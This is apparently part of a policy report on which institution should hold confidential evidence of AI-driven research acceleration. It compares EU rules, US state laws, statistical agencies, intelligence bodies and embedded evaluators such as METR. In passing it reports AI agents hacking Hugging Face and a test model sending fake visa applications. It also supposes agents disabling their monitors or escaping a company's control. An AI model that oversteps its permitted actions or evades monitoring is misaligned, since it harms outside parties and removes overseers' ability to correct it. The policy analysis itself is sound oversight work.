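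These rules restrict disclosure much more than use. The AI Office can open a case against a company based on the company's own answers, and it can share those answers. Under the 2024 text of *Article 75, EU AI Act*, it has up to 30 days to send a national authority any information relevant to whether a high-risk AI system breaks the rules. The Commission can also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Article 78 also allows for official warnings, though it doesn't define what would justify one.

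The public has a weaker claim. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, the Commission can refuse to release documents in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. According to a critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favours companies too much because they can often obstruct access merely by asserting that something is a trade secret. That is a serious problem for outsiders, but probably a smaller one for the AI Office, which has since gained the power to fine companies that withhold answers.

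The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models relies mainly on Article 78 for confidentiality and adds little protection itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities a developer should consider, so the AI Office may already hold some relevant test results.

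The AI Office first used its new powers to demand information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, if an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that had to report a doubling of its research speed would certainly take these powers into account.

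The Commission did not name the recipients in August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's hacking incidents because the AI Office considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The reported topics did not include the automation of research. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Evidence about models that a company uses only for its own research could raise the same doubt, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market.

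### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have based their laws on nearly the same template. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is the closest these laws come to requiring acceleration evidence. The summaries go to different offices, with different rules about who else may see them:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
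|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who may read the summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorisation | Staff with a specific need to know, including the attorney general's |
| Passing them on | Not mentioned in the sharing clause | Allowed, to other government bodies | Not mentioned in the sharing clause |
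| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, with a drafting doubt | Exempt |
| Yearly report to the governor and legislature | Anonymised data on incidents, from 2027 | Incidents and other relevant safety information, from 2028 | Incidents and other relevant safety information, by January 2029 |

California law lets the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general share reports of critical safety incidents and reports from protected employees with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies. The sharing clause doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk. If a summary revealed that AI agents had taken over most of a company's research, a cautious lawyer might advise the office not to forward it, while another might argue that the governor needed to know. Officials shouldn't have to settle that question during an emergency.

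New York comes closest to treating the recipient as an ordinary regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Those copies stay exempt from public-records requests. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they share an incident report, while New York's may consider it but don't have to.

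According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed New York's changes on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They give the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules. The new office could probably use these powers to require a quarterly return on research automation, if it decided that this would promote safety and transparency. It would first have to fix a small drafting problem, because the public-records exemption covers internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court might treat this as an obvious slip, but companies would prefer not to rely on that.

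The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The company publishes a redacted version of the audit report, and the state can request access only to a version with permitted redactions. An auditor that the company pays could therefore learn more than the officials responsible for protecting the public.

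All three laws require officials to review incident reports, but none requires anybody to review the internal-use summaries. None of them bars the attorney general, who brings the enforcement cases, from using a company's summary as evidence against it, so the company's lawyers would have to assume that a candid sentence might be quoted in a lawsuit.

### A law that forbids enforcement

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted with changes in 2018, removes that risk for one kind of federal data. It protects answers an agency collects under a promise to use them only for statistics, which describe or analyse groups without identifying their members. Nobody may use an identifiable answer for regulation, law enforcement or any other decision affecting the rights of the company that gave it. The agency can't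 release the answer under the Freedom of Information Act, and it needs the company's informed consent to disclose it for any purpose other than statistics.

Staff who knowingly break the rule commit a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Staff at the American AI institute face at most one year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act.

A statistical office can still require companies to answer. CIPSEA doesn't make answers mandatory, but other laws do for particular surveys, including the Census Bureau's yearly survey of business research spending. The penalties are small, so the system depends on companies having little reason to lie. The Census Act's maximum fine for a deliberately false answer is $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

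### One company's return

Suppose a company finds that its models improved last quarter at 2.1 times their earlier rate and that AI led 45% of its research, up from 30% the quarter before. It has to file a return with these figures. Under New York's sharing rules and under CIPSEA, the return would travel very differently:

| Stage | Regulator | Statistical office |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the return | Lawyers ask what each figure could trigger | Staff fill in a standard form |
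| Checking it | Officials question odd figures and can use the answers in a case | Statisticians question odd figures but can't report the company |
| Sharing it | The attorney general and other government bodies may see it | Only staff and approved agents under the same duty of secrecy may see it |
| Publishing | Perhaps an anonymised comment in a yearly report | An industry average each quarter, if it doesn't reveal one company's figure |
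| Acting on it | The state can investigate, and sue if the company broke its own safety framework | Nobody can use the return against the company |

Suppose stricter rules begin when research speed doubles. A company filing with a regulator has a strong incentive to find a defensible method that gives a speedup of 1.9 instead of 2.1. The statistical office would have an accurate figure but couldn't act on it, leaving the regulator to act on a misleading one. In a survey of thousands of firms, statisticians might notice a suspicious number of answers just below the threshold, but with four frontier developers they couldn't tell a pattern from a coincidence.

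The published average would also hide a lot. If the other three companies reported 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, the average would be

$$
\frac{2.1 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 1.0}{4} = 1.3
$$

Readers would see a mild acceleration in the industry average, although one company had more than doubled its speed and the others had barely changed. The statistical office might not be able to publish even this average, because a company that knows its own figure can learn something from it about its rivals' figures.

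### Does separation make people more candid?

American aviation offers some evidence. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems and promised them limited protection from punishment. Many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The programme has since received more than a million reports.

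This is encouraging, but pilots reported individual mistakes, and NASA could easily hide a name among thousands. Anyone who follows AI could probably guess which of four companies had filed an unusual return. A frontier developer could also gain a great deal by exaggerating or hiding an industry trend, while a pilot gains little.

Companies can have reasons to mislead even a body that can't punish them. The British Bankers' Association had no enforcement powers over LIBOR, yet banks sent it false figures to look healthier and to profit from trades. A statistical office would remove the motive to look healthier by keeping each company's figure secret, but the financial motive would remain if large sums depended on the result. For example, if Congress ordered the industry to slow down whenever the average passed 1.3, every company would have a reason to understate its own figure.

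Legislators could also try to make a regulator less threatening by barring it from using an honest return as evidence of a violation, while still letting it punish a false or missing one. This seems worth doing because it would reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. But it wouldn't help much if the company mainly feared a delay to its next model, because a regulator can order a delay to protect the public without accusing the company of anything.

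### When the statistics show an emergency

If a company's return shows that its research speed has doubled and that its AI agents have been disabling their monitors, the statistician who reads it can't lawfully send it to a regulator without the company's consent. The office could publish an average early, but that might be too vague to help, and the statistician could go to prison for telling anyone more.

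The wall between the statistical office and the regulator protects only the return a company files, not its underlying records. A regulator with its own legal powers could still demand those records if it had a reason, and the published average could provide one. A law could require the regulator to inspect every frontier developer whenever the average passed a set value, so nobody would have to identify the company that caused the rise.

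This method is slow, and a company could still defeat it. If the trigger were an average of 1.3, the company in the example could keep the average at 1.275 by reporting 2.0 instead of 2.1. A secret trigger would be harder to avoid, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator had ignored it.

Governments have also removed statistical protections when they considered the need urgent. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census data for the war effort. The Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. In 1991, the Justice Department concluded that the government's energy statistics agency had to give the department's antitrust lawyers data on individual companies. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the attorney general seek a court order for federal education survey records in terrorism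 investigations.

CIPSEA now gives stronger protection than the energy agency had in 1991, but Congress can change the law at any time. An AI company would be right to doubt that its return would stay confidential if it showed that the company was losing control of its research agents. Most people would want Congress to break the promise of confidentiality in that case.

It would be better to write an emergency exception before collecting any evidence, as the aviation programme did for accidents and crimes, so that companies would know what they were agreeing to. But the companies closest to an emergency would have the strongest reason to make their reports look less alarming, so even a carefully written exception would be least effective in an actual emergency.

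A statistical office would therefore be a poor sole custodian. It could still collect spending, staffing and computing figures on fixed definitions, as METR proposed in 2025, and build the long record that AI evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, lack. Inspectors with access to logs and unreleased models would have to work separately from the statistical office. They should collect their own evidence from the companies, because using the statistical returns would break the promise of confidentiality that makes those returns worth having.

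## Should intelligence agencies or the White House hold the evidence?

An intelligence agency could show the president alarming figures within hours, while a statistician who reads them in a return can't legally show them to anyone who could act on them. The agencies also have cleared staff and isolated networks, and they study foreign AI laboratories. But they serve a government that buys AI, wants to stay ahead of China and has fought publicly with one of the companies whose secrets it would hold.

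### Comparing American and foreign laboratories

How a president should respond to a speed-up at an American company depends partly on how fast its foreign rivals are progressing. Suppose the company is six months ahead of a foreign laboratory and its research doubles in speed, so that it makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 24 months. If the foreign laboratory still makes 12 months of progress a year, the lead grows to 18 months, and the president could ask the company to slow down without giving up its lead. If the foreign laboratory has sped up 2.5 times, it makes 30 months of progress and the lead is gone after a year. A custodian with only American records couldn't tell these cases apart.

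The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) urged the next Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to order "net assessments" comparing the US position in important technologies with that of its rivals. Evidence of acceleration would improve the American half of such a comparison, but the foreign half would usually remain a rough guess. Even after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR could only place the company's speed-up between 1.5 and 2.8, and spies will rarely get that much access to a Chinese company.

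An intelligence agency could restrict the evidence to cleared staff, but too few of them might understand it. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and many of the best AI researchers working in America are foreign.

### The NSA's classified tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA and several departments develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", outside organisations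 that get it early. The government helps choose these partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

The tests cover hacking but not research speed. The 30-day period also ends when the model is released, so the government might never get access to a model that a company kept for its own research. If a company used a model internally for five months before releasing it, the government would miss the first four.

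Officials could still extend the arrangement to acceleration evidence, and companies might find it hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the voluntary process could turn into "de facto compliance expectations".

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it. Nobody outside the agency can catch the mistake if it delays a harmless model or misses a dangerous one. Developers have less reason to take part because they can't examine the tests or check that the agency treats competitors equally.

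The memo's other criticism is that the government has no published criteria for trusted partners. This weakness would matter for acceleration evidence too, because a custodian has to decide who else may see it. A similar body, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, started in 2021 without clear membership criteria, and its first members were largely the biggest cloud and security companies.

A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. The centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still decide. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, which is an improvement because it would help them resist pressure from a developer. But they do depend on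 the Defense Department and other agencies, so they would be badly placed to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a use for the skills it measures. For years it kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that helped it spy. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. That May, the WannaCry attack used the tool against unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. An agency that learned how a company had automated its research might likewise put keeping the method for its own use ahead of reporting the danger.

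The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The White House has also kept the detailed framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part.

### The Super Intelligence Force

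On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel chief and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

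Its first action was to tell companies to report incidents. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traced the demand to incidents that Anthropic had disclosed. One of the company's test models had sent 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but the department processed none of them.

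RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* says the Force now expects AI companies to report security breaches immediately, fix the damage, and cooperate with the affected institutions and with federal and state law enforcement. The Force's statement set no penalties for late reports, and UA.News adds that it is unclear how the government would monitor compliance, so "mandate" overstates what is so far a forceful demand.

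It is also unclear which office will receive the reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says Michael will build a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other issues. A company would probably have to report that its agents had disabled their monitors, but probably not that its research had doubled in speed.

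The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to recommend what the government should do. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which would be a natural place to recommend collecting evidence of acceleration.

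The Force can reach the president faster than any other possible holder of the evidence, but Trump may not want to hear its warning. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He may be right, but the Force's stated task is to keep America in the lead, so evidence of a dangerous speed-up would also be evidence that the Force was succeeding.

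Companies would worry about who else read their reports. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that this task force is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Without a rule separating the two, a company's lawyers should assume that prosecutors might see anything the company sends to Clayton's group.

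### Customer, critic and custodian

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The company wanted to bar the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief from Congress's research service. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk.

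Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), and one official admitted that removing it would be painful. The government had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the threats "inherently contradictory" in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026), because labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk treated it as a danger, while using the act treated Claude as essential.

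By late April the White House was drafting a way around the risk label so that agencies could use Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The June restrictions may have been justified. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, said Amodei had been slow to cooperate over a jailbreak, while a source close to Anthropic said the two sides had been meeting daily. The public could not tell whether the government was responding to a security problem or continuing the earlier quarrel.

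A government that held Anthropic's acceleration evidence during such a dispute would have a strong bargaining advantage. Records of computing use and spending would show how long Anthropic could afford to keep its models offline. A permission list might show which research depended on a model the government was about to restrict. An agency that badly needed Claude might instead go easy on Anthropic. Both pressures existed within four months, so a rule that only barred hostile use of the evidence wouldn't be enough.

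Courts gave Anthropic some protection. According to Harris and Cho, a court permanently blocked one important designation after finding constitutional and procedural flaws in it. An appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Pentagon can still remove the company's products. Even when judges reverse an official decision, officials still know what they have read.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June order also risked discouraging foreign governments from relying on American AI. A custodian run by an intelligence agency would have even more trouble persuading them. If the NSA announced that American research was progressing normally, China would have little reason to believe it, and inspectors elsewhere still remember American spying through UNSCOM.

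### A civilian duty that lapsed

The United States has tried compulsory reporting to a civilian department. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests to the Commerce Department. The department demanded this information under the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

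The reports stayed confidential. When the reporting began, a Commerce Department spokesperson wouldn't name the companies that had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). A civilian recipient can therefore keep secrets too, without having to classify everything it learns.

| | Commerce reports, until January 2025 | Executive Order 14409 | Super Intelligence Force |
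|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | Reporting system still to come |
| Information | Training plans, security and test results | Access to models with advanced hacking skills | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents |
| Duty on companies | Compulsory | Voluntary | Demanded, with no stated penalty |
| Research speed | Not covered | Not covered | Not mentioned |

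The 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act could have grown to cover research automation, but it rested on a president's order, which the next president revoked on his first day in office. In 2026 the government threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. A company asked to report under that law again would remember both episodes. Congress could write a narrower law that required reports but gave officials no power over the company's products.

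### Errors behind classification

Classified findings are harder to correct because most people who could spot an error never see them. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic could see that the baseline covered only 2023 to 2025 and question whether progress had been unusually slow in those years. If an agency classified the same analysis, even Anthropic's researchers might not be allowed to read its conclusions about their work.

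Officials can also publish a selective version of the evidence. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and released a public paper based on it. In 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the Senate's intelligence committee found that the public paper had dropped many of the estimate's caveats and didn't name the agencies that disagreed. A public statement that AI research was "under control" could hide a similar disagreement.

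Some secrecy is necessary. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classifying the NSA's tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

Export controls offer a better model. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have long published the thresholds for controlled technology, such as encryption strength, while classifying their assessment methods. For acceleration evidence, the government could publish how large a speed-up triggers a review and how it defines a speed-up, and classify only what it knew about foreign laboratories and how it knew it.

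### Committees and inspectors general

The House and Senate intelligence committees can check information that the public can't see. By law, intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", and their members can question officials in closed sessions. But members who find a problem may be unable to explain it to voters. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be stunned by the government's secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but secrecy rules kept them from saying why. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked proof that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

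Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government agencies, can alert Congress when an agency's leaders won't. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress, so the inspector general told Congress's intelligence committees that it existed, and they received it within three weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

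The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a modest improvement. After a whistleblower gives notice that they want to contact the committees, the inspector general would have seven days to tell them how to do so securely. That is reasonable for most complaints, but it is a long time if AI agents are escaping a company's control.

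These checks work much better for an intelligence agency than for the White House, which has no inspector general and whose advisers often refuse to testify. They cover only part of the Force's work. One inspector general could examine Clayton's work as intelligence chief, and another could examine Michael's at the Pentagon, but neither could easily investigate what the group told the president. As with CAISSI, Congress could close part of this gap by requiring that the committees get the Force's findings when the president does. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department a similar duty after a serious incident.

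Congress could also keep the American records with a civilian custodian and have the intelligence agencies add a classified comparison with foreign laboratories. The custodian should finish and date its unclassified findings first, because a document that includes classified information usually becomes classified.

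## Should independent evaluators hold the evidence?

METR has examined more evidence of acceleration than any government agency has acknowledged seeing. It can't prosecute a company, delay its products or sell a competing model, so companies have less to fear from it than from most other candidates. But outside testers have usually seen very little. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers sharing a single connection to a model and hitting usage caps before they could run a thorough test. Testers with such limited access can learn how a model behaves, but not how the company used it to build the next one.

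### Employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of them. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to resident bank supervisors and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever other developers do, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

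Six days later Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended, but the list doesn't include measuring research speed. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

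The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in late September, didn't supply those standards. It made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures but didn't specify the method, so each company had to negotiate terms with its evaluators.

### Who approves the report

Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

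Confidentiality clauses are normal in consulting, but in these evaluations the confidential information may be the finding itself. Suppose an evaluator learns that AI agents invented the training method behind half of a company's recent progress. That finding is a trade secret, but it is also what the public most needs to know.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out what the sources described, because both concern the companies' current positions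 and the sources said the talks had changed quickly. Anthropic had reportedly become more open by 8 October.

A week later Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the withheld text.

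METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it named, currently has weaker rights than METR.

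Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter a great deal for judging acceleration. If a new design made training twice as efficient, METR might see the improvement but be unable to judge whether people or AI agents had come up with the design. Withholding privileged information is easier to defend, since AI companies lack the legal protection that lets banks show it to supervisors without losing the privilege.

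OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also praises OpenAI for later releasing data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so anyone can now check the data for a faster fall, which would be some evidence of acceleration.

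### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR studied acceleration at Anthropic for 11 weeks under an older, looser arrangement. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that the work began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them. Anthropic had a broad right to redact. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

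Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't compare those interpretations for themselves.

The same study also provides the best argument so far for having evaluators hold the evidence. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.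 Outsiders with only the public report couldn't have known this, and they learned it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR had done a more limited review of Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on non-public evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. A custodian should make that judgement every time, because nobody else who has read the evidence is free to make it.

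### Carrying secrets to a rival

Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion to stop evaluators from taking what they learn to a competitor. Company employees would watch the evaluators as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one laboratory couldn't work at another at the same time.

An observer might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but would also see which files the evaluator opened and which employees talked to the evaluator. Staff are less likely to admit that a headline figure is misleading with a colleague in the room. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. This seems a reasonable limit on observation.

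The effect of the second precaution depends on whether it covers people or whole organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban evidently doesn't cover all of METR. Accenture also expects to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A ban on individuals would mainly require more staff. An evaluator with teams of six at each of four companies would need 24 people, instead of one team that moved between companies. A ban on organisations would prevent any evaluator from comparing companies. One evaluator might accept a company's claim that AI "leads" 26% of its research, and another might approve a figure of 15% elsewhere, without either noticing that the companies had counted the same kind of work differently.

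Confidential evidence could reach governments as well as rivals. METR partners with Britain's AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which can fine some of the companies METR examines. This is useful public work, and nothing suggests that METR has misused a company's data in it. Contracts should still specify which evidence METR's staff may use when they advise officials.

### Six days at OpenAI

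METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested how well access works when a company has something embarrassing to explain. They went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the work continue, and the researchers praised the access it finally gave them. But if the researchers had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from incomplete records. An assessor who visits for two days and receives a well-organized set of files may never discover that some records are missing.

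OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. More seriously, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and METR and Redwood's admission is unusually direct evidence for her view.

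The terms METR has worked under in 2026 vary a lot:

| Work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, escorted and using OpenAI's devices | A broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, published in August | Six days over three visits | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
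| Acceleration study at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data over 11 weeks, and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Six people with offices and access to internal systems | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |

In the first of these, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got the summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The terms in the last row are much better, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

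More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR partly meet the first two. The third is harder to secure by contract, since a company can retaliate just by not renewing it.

Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of the August risk report is decent evidence that it can be independent. The objection about authority remains,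 and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes it look stronger, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### One report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covered February and March and drew on confidential information from four competing companies. Because the companies had the right to redact that information, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything for months.

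METR's wider rules explain some of this caution. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Few colleagues can therefore check the work. METR has had no known leak of such information, although METR (2026) counts two security incidents that year as near-misses.

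Ajeya Cotra, who worked on that report, has since argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should show the public their evidence instead of asking people to trust their verdicts. Cotra points out that the study of how people might lose control of AI is very new. Researchers have no settled way to measure the danger, and companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the results.

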